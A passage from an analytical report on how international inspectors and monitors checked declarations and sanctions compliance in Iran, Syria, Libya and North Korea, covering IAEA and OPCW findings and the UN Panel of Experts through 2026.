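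New cameras would record only what happened after they were installed. Production logs and invoices for steel and carbon fibre might narrow the range of estimates, but Iran itself would supply most of these records. The IAEA has concluded that it will never restore continuity of knowledge for the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

Iran's enrichment plants remained under ordinary safeguards, so inspectors could still measure the uranium in them. Just before the strikes of June 2025, these plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Nobody outside the country knew how many more Iran had in storage.

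### Uranium at undeclared sites

The system had also started from an incomplete inventory. In 2018 Israel seized a large archive of Iranian papers on past nuclear weapons work, and its prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took surface samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, although someone had already removed the containers stored there. Traces of uranium can thus remain detectable for months after a clean-up, but the inspectors knew where to look only because another government had told them.

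The agency asked for access to two more sites in January 2020, and Iran refused until that August. The JCPOA's 24-day limit never applied because the agency had made the requests under the additional protocol, which sets no deadline for settling a refusal. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had demolished the buildings so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the agency saw no point in another visit.

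The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency judged that all three sites were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. According to Iran International, the agency also complained that Iran had "sanitized" locations and given inaccurate explanations.

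Iran replied in *INFCIRC/1297* that its security services had found further clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. Sabotage could explain uranium scattered in a warehouse, but it is a weaker explanation for the demolition at Lavisan-Shian or for why several sites fit one programme.

The work was over 20 years old, so it does not mean that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. The missing nuclear material is a more current problem. In its *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, noted that the IAEA had for the first time directly linked the undeclared sites to nuclear material that remains missing in Iran. If Iran still has that material, it could skip the first of the four steps without using any material that inspectors have ever monitored.

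### From the board's finding to the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. A year later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

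The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the strikes began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's standard (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

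On the first day of the strikes, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. The IAEA replied that Iran must declare any transfer to another location, but has received no account of the material since. Unlike the centrifuges, this uranium had a detailed record until the day before the attack, so inspectors could compare whatever they found with known quantities. The bombing has made that comparison much harder. If a recovery team dug out 400 kg, it might not be able to tell whether the other 41 kg, about one bomb's worth, was in the rubble or had been moved elsewhere.

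Britain, France and Germany started the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They had to act before 18 October, when their power to do so would expire. The Security Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. As the mechanism's designers intended, a veto could not block the return, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. The IAEA again had to report whether Iran was obeying the resolutions of 2006 to 2010, although it had hardly any access to check.

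Meanwhile, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the agency's board demanded full information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. In June it regained access to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but to no other declared facility. A US-Iranian memorandum of 17 June provided for diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian summary of a later IAEA report. Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran had no plans to admit them (The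 Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

Inspectors now depend mostly on satellite images. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites but 440 kg of uranium* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council in October that these images showed no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. Such images are useful for detecting large construction but much less so for tracking cylinders that fit on a lorry. In February the IAEA had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried.

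In a report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). It could not locate the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. This finding describes what inspectors can establish and is not an accusation of diversion.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said later that month that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it has some merit, because an accurate declaration of where the uranium is could also help an enemy choose targets.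 A government that expects more bombing has a reason to conceal its uranium even if it doesn't plan to build a weapon, and inspectors outside the country can't tell which motive it has.

### Two judgements of the agreement

Defenders of the JCPOA argue that it worked while the parties honoured it, and the monitoring record from 2016 to 2019 supports them. Even in 2025, all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes, and inspectors could still measure the most dangerous material to within a few kilograms. But Iran announced most of its breaches after 2019, so we can learn a good deal from the record about how well inspectors measured declared uranium, but little about whether they would have found a secret plant.

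Critics reply that Iran never had to account fully for its past nuclear work. In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. Iran had not answered all of the agency's questions, but the agency's board closed the inquiry, and sanctions relief followed a month later. Inspectors' findings from 2019 onwards strengthened this criticism considerably. However, insisting on a complete confession might have prevented any agreement, and a government that had seen what happened to Iraq would have had reason to doubt that confessing would help it.

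The other complaint is that the limits expired too soon. The cap on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026 and the cap on enriched uranium in January 2031, so a patient government could have waited. Nobody can know whether Iran would have done so, because the United States left before any of the main nuclear limits ran out. The monitoring of centrifuge production, where gaps in the record are hardest for inspectors to repair, was due to last until 2036. Iran ended it in 2021, after the United States reimposed its own sanctions and Iran lost much of what it stood to gain by complying.

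## Syria: what was found after the government fell

For ten years the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning them, maintained that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons had serious gaps. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied hiding anything. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into places his government had kept closed, and in May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They have begun comparing Syria's declaration with what is on the ground, which inspectors in Iran can't yet do. The OPCW was right that the declaration was incomplete, although most of the specific questions it raised are still open.

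### What destroying the declared stockpile proved

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

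Destroying the 1,300 tonnes was an achievement, since nobody can use those chemicals again. But it tested only the correctness of Syria's declaration, and inspectors learned nothing about chemicals that Syria had left off the list. Destroying the production facilities also made later checks harder, because inspectors can't take new samples from destroyed equipment.

In December 2024 the head of the OPCW was still concerned that Syria might have failed to declare significant amounts of chemical weapons, and that inspectors could not verify what had happened to other weapons it had declared. The second problem resembles the one Iraq created by destroying missiles without supervision.

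Sarin attacks in 2017 made it very hard to believe that Syria had no chemical weapons left. The OPCW concluded in April 2020 that Assad's forces had carried out two such attacks on the northern town of Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must either have kept some sarin back in 2013 or have made more since. The declaration was false from the start if Syria kept some back, but it could have been true when submitted if Syria made the sarin later. The attacks alone could not show which had happened, though Syria was in breach of the treaty either way.

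In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare everything it still held, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote.

### How the assessment team worked

The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to deal with the gaps in Syria's declaration. The team visited sites, took samples, requested documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. It compared the results with the declaration and asked Syrian officials about the contradictions. By November 2020 the two sides had held more than 20 meetings without resolving all the questions, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

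Sampling was useful because nerve agents leave breakdown products that can persist for years, so inspectors could compare a site's declared history with what a laboratory found there. A warehouse that held only empty bombs should have no traces of sarin, and any traces would need an explanation. Interviews and documents could supply one, but Assad's government controlled access to the archives and to most of the witnesses.

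Syria amended its declaration repeatedly. In 2014, for example, it revealed a research facility and a laboratory for making ricin, a plant poison, neither of which it had listed. These amendments improved the declaration but did not make it much more trustworthy, because they could have come from a government correcting honest mistakes or from one admitting only what inspectors were about to prove, as Iraq had done for years.

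### The plant that Syria said it had never used

On one of the open issues, the team could refute Syria's declaration but could not establish what a correct one would contain. Syria had declared a chemical weapons production plant but said the plant had never produced any chemical weapons. In late 2020 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that evidence gathered since 2014 indicated that Syria had made nerve agents there, filled weapons with them, or both.

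The first step in such a case is to rule out innocent explanations. Workers might have brought in second-hand equipment from a plant that did make nerve agents, or carried traces in on their clothes. A single positive sample would leave those possibilities open, but several samples from different parts of the process, supported by other information, make them much less likely.

The next step is to work out what the discovery does to the rest of the declaration. Inspectors have to make the following account balance:

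agent made = agent handed over + agent used + agent destroyed or lost + agent still held

In a hypothetical case, a country says it made 100 tonnes, handed over 90 and used or lost 10, which would leave it with nothing. If a plant it described as unused had made another 5 tonnes, those 5 tonnes would be unaccounted for even if inspectors had correctly weighed and destroyed all 90. The country might have used them all in tests or attacks, or might still have them in storage.

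Samples can't show how much is missing. A trace on a pipe shows that an agent was present, but a plant that ran for a week may leave traces similar to those from one that ran for a year. Inspectors need production logs, purchase records or interviews with the people who ran the plant to work out the quantity. The OPCW therefore asked Syria to declare exactly which agents it had made or put into weapons there, and how much of each. Syria did not provide the figures, and the issue stayed open.

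Between 2014 and 2026 the OPCW reported 26 such issues and resolved seven. The other 19 were still open in September 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. These figures are a poor measure of how much Syria had hidden, because an issue may concern anything from a missing logbook to several tonnes of agent.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Inspectors began visiting sites again in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the inspectors had information suggesting that over 100 others might have been involved. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. At that pace they would need about six years to reach the rest.

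Some of the early evidence came from buried barrels. Samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at a site Syria had never declared.

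The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026), the team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's representative to the OPCW said the finds included more than 70 munitions in total, as well as ingredients for sarin. The OPCW has confirmed the discovery but has not yet confirmed that count.

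The same report said that Syria might have needed to declare at least four of the about 20 sites inspectors had visited, up from two in February. Inspectors went to high-priority sites first, so the share that needed declaring is probably lower among the other 100.

In June Syria's new government amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty chemical munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs found in May, its first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. The 42 bombs were empty, so they don't account for any of the missing agent. But the treaty counts an empty bomb designed to carry a chemical agent as a chemical weapon, so Assad's government should have declared them.

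Inspectors were still making discoveries in early November 2026, when they identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to a statement by the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, reported by the Syrian state news agency SANA.

Russia, Assad's long-time ally, disputes much of this. Its UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that the OPCW was looking for "so-called concealed elements" to blame the former government, and that it had dragged out the process for more than a decade (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*). The finds in May make it hard to maintain that there was nothing to look for. A narrower but stronger objection is that the new government wants to discredit Assad, and inspectors now get many of their documents and witnesses through it. That is a reason for caution about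 figures that only Damascus has supplied. It matters less for the bombs, which inspectors saw themselves, and for the barrel samples, which they took themselves and sent to outside laboratories.

### The 75 missing cylinders

The new government has been far more helpful than the old one, but it doesn't always control or even know about what it inherited. In August 2025, former experts from the weapons programme told the OPCW about a site in the Aleppo area. They said it held large storage containers for chemical ingredients and 75 undeclared cylinders, which might count as chemical weapons. Assad's air force had used such cylinders before. The OPCW has concluded that an air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring at least 35 people.

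Inspectors spent months arranging a visit, partly because the area was dangerous. On 10 December 2025 the OPCW reminded Syria in writing to leave suspected sites undisturbed. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 February 2026) reports that when the team arrived on 27 January 2026, more than a dozen of the large containers had been emptied and the cylinders were gone. The Syrian officials with the team said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day the authorities said that the cylinders had been removed from the site on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders.

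The cylinders may have been stolen for scrap, or cleared away by soldiers who didn't know what they were. A new government may struggle to pass an instruction from its diplomats in The Hague to a guard outside Aleppo. The timing is less reassuring, since the cylinders survived for a year after Assad fell and vanished two weeks after the OPCW's reminder. Syria's army opened an investigation and has shared preliminary findings with the OPCW. Even a complete and honest investigation may not recover the evidence. If the cylinders were cut up for scrap, nobody can reliably count all 75 or test what each one held.

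Assad's government had also lost cylinders. In 2021 it reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to a deadly incident at Douma in 2018. It had moved them about 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them, without telling the OPCW. Observers were much readier to suspect Assad's government than its successor, with good reason, since it was accused of using such cylinders and had refused for years to answer questions. But when a cylinder is lost, inspectors lose the evidence of what it contained, even if the government responsible meant well.

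Syria has the same treaty obligations whoever governs it, so in law the new authorities are amending their own state's false declaration, even though other people ran the secret programme they are trying to describe. The foreign minister says that Assad's government hid or destroyed records, and that establishing the programme's full scope will take more work. The new government could therefore make an honest declaration that is incomplete simply because it doesn't know what is missing. In March 2026 the OPCW said it had begun a comprehensive reassessment, including a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

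Syria handed inspectors 34 boxes of documents in January and another three, with more than 7,500 pages, in March. By October it said that the total had passed 100,000 documents. These may help establish what samples can't show, such as how much agent a plant made, and may lead inspectors to more sites.

Other governments affect the pace of the work. Syria's UN ambassador said in September that Israeli attacks had at times brought it to "a complete halt" and forced the cancellation of inspection visits (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the disruption. The OPCW is also missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff in November that deployments to Syria would be among the activities paused in December (The Times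 of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

### Restoring Syria's rights before the questions were answered

Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights only after the OPCW's head reported that it had done everything the council demanded in July 2020. In May 2026 it had not completed any of those demands. But in November 2025 the treaty's members had agreed to let the council decide whether to restore the rights, taking account of "any progress made". The council restored them by consensus on 9 July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, noted that 19 of the 26 issues were still open and that Syria had not fully met the original condition.

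The council gave up some leverage by acting early, and if cooperation fades it will have to build support for a new suspension. But holding to the original condition would have punished the new government for not providing information that it may not have. It would also have repeated a problem from Iraq, where admitting to hidden weapons in 1995 left the government further from sanctions relief. Syria disclosed hidden facilities in June and regained its vote in July. Other governments with false declarations to correct may notice that, although the example is of limited use to leaders who would have to admit their own lies, because Syria's new leaders were exposing the previous government's.

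### Libya, and how often inspectors are right

Libya's government, which fell in 2011, had also hidden chemical weapons. Muammar Gaddafi had renounced them in December 2003, and Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs and a production plant. Libya crushed the bombs that year and had destroyed about half of the mustard agent when the uprising began in February 2011.

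After the revolution, Libya's new authorities reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi's government had left out of its declaration. In January 2012 OPCW inspectors confirmed that the omissions included more mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells, which they identified as chemical munitions. The hidden agent added little to the declared stock, but shells filled with mustard agent are easier to use in a war than agent stored in bulk.

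Inspectors correctly suspected that Syria's declaration was false, but Libya's false declaration attracted little suspicion for seven years, perhaps because Gaddafi had volunteered it and was visibly destroying what he had listed. Before the Libyan revolution, the OPCW had not publicly challenged Libya's declaration as it later did Syria's, and many governments regarded Libya as a model of voluntary disarmament. A party can therefore cooperate fully over everything on its list and still hold something back, and inspectors who judge a declaration by the party's behaviour at declared sites will miss this.

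Neither case can establish how often inspectors' suspicions are correct. Even with Iraq in 2002, where suspicion of hidden stockpiles proved mistaken, there are only one correct suspicion, one wrong one and one false declaration that few people suspected, which is too little to calculate an error rate. The cases are also unusual because outsiders learned the truth only after a government had fallen. A government that stays in power can maintain a false declaration indefinitely, and may never be able to prove a true one.

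The OPCW said that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, whereas in 2002 several governments said that Iraq had weapons. The OPCW's statement would also have been true of Iraq's declaration, but it would not have explained the gaps. Even in Syria, where inspectors have found bombs, they have yet to establish how much nerve agent Assad's government made.

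## North Korea: monitoring by a panel of experts without access

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009 and has not let them back, whereas inspectors in Syria eventually got into sites that Assad's government had closed. North Korea openly says that it has nuclear weapons, but makes no declaration that anyone could check. The UN has therefore relied on other governments to report how they apply its sanctions on North Korea. From 2009 it also had a small panel of experts, who tried to work out from outside the country who was breaking the sanctions. The panel exposed a good deal, including evidence that Russia was importing North Korean arms. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate.

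### What other governments must declare

The Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017 in response to six nuclear tests and many missile launches. A committee of all 15 Council members, known as the 1718 Committee after the first resolution, oversees the sanctions. At a briefing by the UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2024), the chair called the sanctions the most comprehensive UN sanctions in force and acknowledged that they place heavy demands on governments.

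North Korea rejects the resolutions, so other governments must tell the committee what they have done to apply the sanctions. Resolution 2397 (2017) also required them to send home, by December 2019, all North Koreans earning income on their territory, with limited exceptions, and to report on the results. A government that wants to keep its North Korean workers can report nothing or describe them as students.

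Fuel deliveries are easier to measure. The same resolution caps the refined petroleum that all countries together may supply to North Korea at 500,000 barrels a year. Each supplier must report its deliveries to the committee every 30 days. The committee's secretary adds up the reports and warns all states when the total reaches 75%, 90% and 95% of the cap. All states must stop deliveries once the total reaches 95%.

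Those warnings depend on what suppliers choose to declare. A supplier that leaves out most of its deliveries keeps the declared total low, so the order to stop never goes out. Other governments accuse Russia, one of North Korea's main suppliers, of doing this.

### How the Panel built a finding

The Council created the Panel in resolution 1874 (2009), after North Korea's second nuclear test. The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). That was the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven states set up to continue the Panel's work. The Panel had seven members at first and eight from 2013, with expertise in subjects such as missiles, customs, finance and shipping. The UN Secretary-General appointed them in consultation with the committee.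 By custom, each of the five permanent Council members had a national on the Panel, so Russian and Chinese experts helped write its reports.

The panel's job was to gather and analyse information on how states applied the sanctions, especially on breaches, and to recommend improvements. It could not search a ship, demand a document or punish anyone. The resolution only urged governments to cooperate.

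The experts therefore worked mainly from records outside North Korea. Satellite images showed ships in port and containers on the quay. Most large ships broadcast their name, identity number and position by radio, so a gap or contradiction in a ship's track could give the Panel a lead. Company registers named owners and directors. When a government seized a cargo, the experts could ask to see it. In July 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship that had declared a cargo of sugar. Panamanian authorities found Cuban weapons under the sugar, including two fighter jets, and Panel members later examined them.

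The Panel then wrote to the governments and companies involved. A reply might include shipping papers or confirm that a certificate was a forgery. If nobody answered, the Panel could still publish the evidence it had.

Each kind of record was incomplete. A satellite image can show a ship unloading containers but not what is inside them, and a company register lists an owner who may be a stand-in. A finding was strongest when several records agreed and no single party could have falsified them all.

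### The cargo of the *Angara*

The Panel's last report, dated 7 March 2024, was 615 pages long. One of its most important investigations concerned the *Angara*, a Russian cargo ship. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, sets out the evidence in its analysis *UN Panel of Experts* (2024).

Governments gave the Panel its first lead by reporting that the *Angara* was known to carry ammunition. The ship had moved hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to the Russian port of Dunay. On 12 September 2023 it delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility in Konyushkovo Bay. This established the route and the cargo's military destination.

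The Panel released information indicating that the ship carried explosive cargo. Other information suggested that trains had taken its containers to a Russian military supply site near the front in Ukraine. All of this would be unlikely if the cargo were innocent. But the Panel had not seen inside the containers, and 38 North concedes that there was no irrefutable direct evidence of weapons.

Better physical evidence came from Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of a missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. It found Korean characters on some components, a distinctive pattern of bolts around the igniter, and unusual devices for moving the steering vanes. Three Panel members travelled to Ukraine in April and, according to press accounts cited by MSMT, identified the missile as a North Korean Hwasong-11, whose transfer to Russia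 broke the arms embargo.

That August the British researchers documented four more missiles, one with parts stamped "113", which may mean 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, the missile went from the factory to the battlefield in less than eight months, so Russia was still receiving new weapons.

The debris is much stronger evidence about the missiles than about the *Angara*'s cargo. MSMT reports that missiles mostly travelled to Russia by rail or military aircraft, while ships carried artillery shells. Knowing that North Korea was supplying missiles makes it much more likely that the *Angara*'s containers held ammunition, but nobody has published an inspection of any of them.

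### Evasion methods and the records that exposed them

North Korea has often obtained fuel by transfers at sea. Two tankers meet away from port and pass the fuel across by hose, so no harbour office records a delivery to North Korea. Aerial photographs and satellite images of the two ships side by side can reveal the transfer, especially if both ships had stopped broadcasting their positions.

Some ships also use a false identity. In March 2019 the Panel described how the North Korean tanker *Yuk Tung* had used another vessel's identity to take on about 57,600 barrels of fuel, more than a tenth of the annual cap. The fuel was worth $5.7 million, and a major commodity trader, American and Singaporean banks and a British insurer had all failed to notice the deception. A crew can repaint a name or broadcast another ship's number in minutes, but the length of the hull and the layout of the deck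 are hard to change. Investigators can detect the disguise by comparing these features with photographs or by finding the real ship somewhere else.

MSMT found that the ships carrying arms to Russia had no recorded liability insurance, and that many had sailed for months with their tracking switched off. Often they had no recorded inspection in the previous three years. These signs help port officials decide which ships to search, though they don't prove that a ship is smuggling. The Panel had also warned that North Korea was converting ordinary cargo ships to carry fuel, so anyone who watched only tankers would miss these ships.

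Front companies let North Korea buy goods, own ships and move money under names that don't appear on a sanctions list. Investigators look for a director, address or bank account that a new company shares with one already on the list. This method works less well when the company uses a paid stand-in with no earlier connection to North Korea.

The Panel's last report put the number of North Korean workers abroad at more than 100,000, in about 40 countries. Their visa applications, border crossings and wage payments create records. Host governments hold most of these records, and governments that want the labour have little reason to release them.

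Cryptocurrency thefts are unusual because much of the evidence is public. The ledger of a currency such as Bitcoin shows every transfer, so investigators can follow stolen coins from a robbed exchange through a chain of addresses. But the ledger doesn't show who controls an address, so investigators need other evidence to connect one with North Korea, such as the software used in the break-in or intelligence from a government. The Panel was investigating 58 suspected attacks that had taken place over about six years and brought in some $3 billion. Seventeen thefts in 2023 accounted for $750 million of that. According to 38 North's summary, some governments believed that such thefts supplied half of North Korea's foreign income. That share is much less certain than the thefts themselves, because North Korea doesn't publish its income.

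These are only the methods that someone detected. The Panel's reports would not include a method that left no trace outside North Korea, or left traces only in the files of a friendly government.

### Counting the fuel

To estimate fuel deliveries, analysts multiply three numbers:

fuel delivered = number of deliveries × capacity of each tanker × share of the capacity filled

Satellite images and tracking data are good at establishing the first two. The third is harder to establish, although a full tanker sits lower in the water than an empty one.

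In the Panel's last report, 55 states estimated that North Korean tankers had made at least 87 oil deliveries between 1 January and 15 September 2023. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that these carried up to three times the amount permitted for the whole year, and that China and Russia disputed the claim.

The states' upper estimate of 1.5 million barrels implies an average of about 17,200 barrels per delivery. To stay within the cap, the tankers would have had to carry an average of less than about 5,750 barrels. Even if they carried only half the estimated amount, the total would be about 750,000 barrels, still well over the cap. If the count of 87 deliveries is about right, the total therefore probably exceeded the cap even if the tankers were far from full.

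For 2024, two governments reported deliveries of about 300,000 barrels, or 60% of the cap. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that analyses public data, and the BBC studied North Korean tankers at an oil terminal in Russia's Far East. They counted 43 arrivals between March and October and estimated that the tankers had taken more than a million barrels. On those figures, at least 700,000 barrels went undeclared, and more if some of the declared fuel came from elsewhere. The declared total could be complete only if the estimate were more than three times too high.

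In Holland (2024), *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels*, an unnamed US official said that Russia had shipped over 165,000 barrels in March 2024 alone, more than half of what the two governments declared for the entire year. The United States is not a neutral source, and the official gave no method, but eight months at that rate would come to about 1.3 million barrels, close to what the satellite study found.

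Every delivery that suppliers reported may have been real, in which case the declarations were correct but badly incomplete. The declared total reached only 60%, below the 75% mark at which the first warning goes out.

By 2024, the Panel had found the cap breached every year since 2018. According to NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap*, a draft Panel report in 2020 described 56 shipments in the first five months of that year and included a complaint from 43 countries. But the committee works by consensus, so any member can block action. Russia and China did so when the 55 states called for action over the 2023 deliveries. The Panel had no power to make the committee use a better figure, even when it could show that the declared total was far too low.

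### How Russia ended the Panel

The Council had to vote about once a year to renew the Panel's mandate. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the mandate expired on 30 April. About two weeks later, several former members reportedly gave the committee an unfinished report on $147.5 million that North Korea appeared to have laundered through a cryptocurrency service in March (Security Council Report, *August 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024).

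Russia argued that the sanctions were out of date and that the Panel had lost its objectivity. During the negotiations, Russia and China wanted a clause that would end the sanctions themselves after a year, according to 38 North. Both had argued for years that the Council should ease the sanctions, partly because of the harm to ordinary North Koreans.

Critics think Russia wanted to stop the Panel from investigating its arms imports. The timing supports them, since the veto came three weeks after the report on the *Angara* and in the same month that Russia shipped the 165,000 barrels. This doesn't rule out the official explanation, because Russia may have objected to the sanctions and also wanted to avoid being caught breaking them. Whatever its motive, Russia could end the Panel's work because the mandate depended on its consent, and any monitor that needs permission from a state it may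 accuse can be removed in the same way.

The Council could have let the Panel's mandate continue until it voted to end it. It set a similar default in 2015, when it agreed that sanctions on Iran could return unless it voted to keep them lifted. Russia would then have needed at least nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France to end the Panel. But Russia and China also had to accept the original resolution in 2009, and they might well have refused to create a panel they couldn't later close. Yearly renewal may have been necessary to get their agreement, and it kept the Panel running for 14 years.

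The Panel's members tried to agree on every report, which gave experts from accused countries a chance to weaken the text. In September 2018 the US ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the Panel to remove findings about Russian breaches, and the United States held up the amended report. But a finding that had survived objections from Russian and Chinese members was harder to dismiss as American propaganda. Drafts also leaked often, as the 2020 report did. The public then learned of the findings sooner, but smugglers also learned which ships and companies the Panel had identified.

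The sanctions still apply, and suppliers must still report their fuel deliveries, but the UN no longer has an expert body with a mandate to investigate whether those reports are true. By August 2026 the committee also had no chair, because Council members couldn't agree on the year's appointments, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

### A replacement outside the UN

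In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team doesn't need a UN mandate, so Russia can't veto it. It published reports on North Korean arms transfers in May 2025 and on cyber activity that October. It presented the cyber report at UN headquarters in January 2026, and its steering committee held its first meeting in February (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

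The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in at least 17 countries and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It also describes a Russian scheme that admits workers on student visas.

The total is less precise than it looks. China accounts for 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers and Russia for 15,000 to 30,000, which leaves 600 to 1,280 for all the other countries. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the estimates for China and Russia, whose governments have little wish to help. News stories that report about 100,000 workers use the top of the range. The number of countries is well below the Panel's 40, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from workers going home and how much from different counting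 methods.

Before publishing, the team told 35 countries about its findings and gave them a chance to respond, which helps guard against simple errors. But the team printed only replies that offered new, substantive information or described action taken, so readers don't see plain denials or objections to its methods.

The MSMT's dependence on member governments is a more serious weakness. Its first report attributes many claims to "an MSMT participating state", without naming the state or explaining how it knew. One such state said that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. Using public data, the Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. It counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain much of the gap. In March 2026 it published a new estimate of 8 to 11 million since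 mid-2023. Outsiders can examine how the Centre reached its figures, but not how the unnamed state reached its own.

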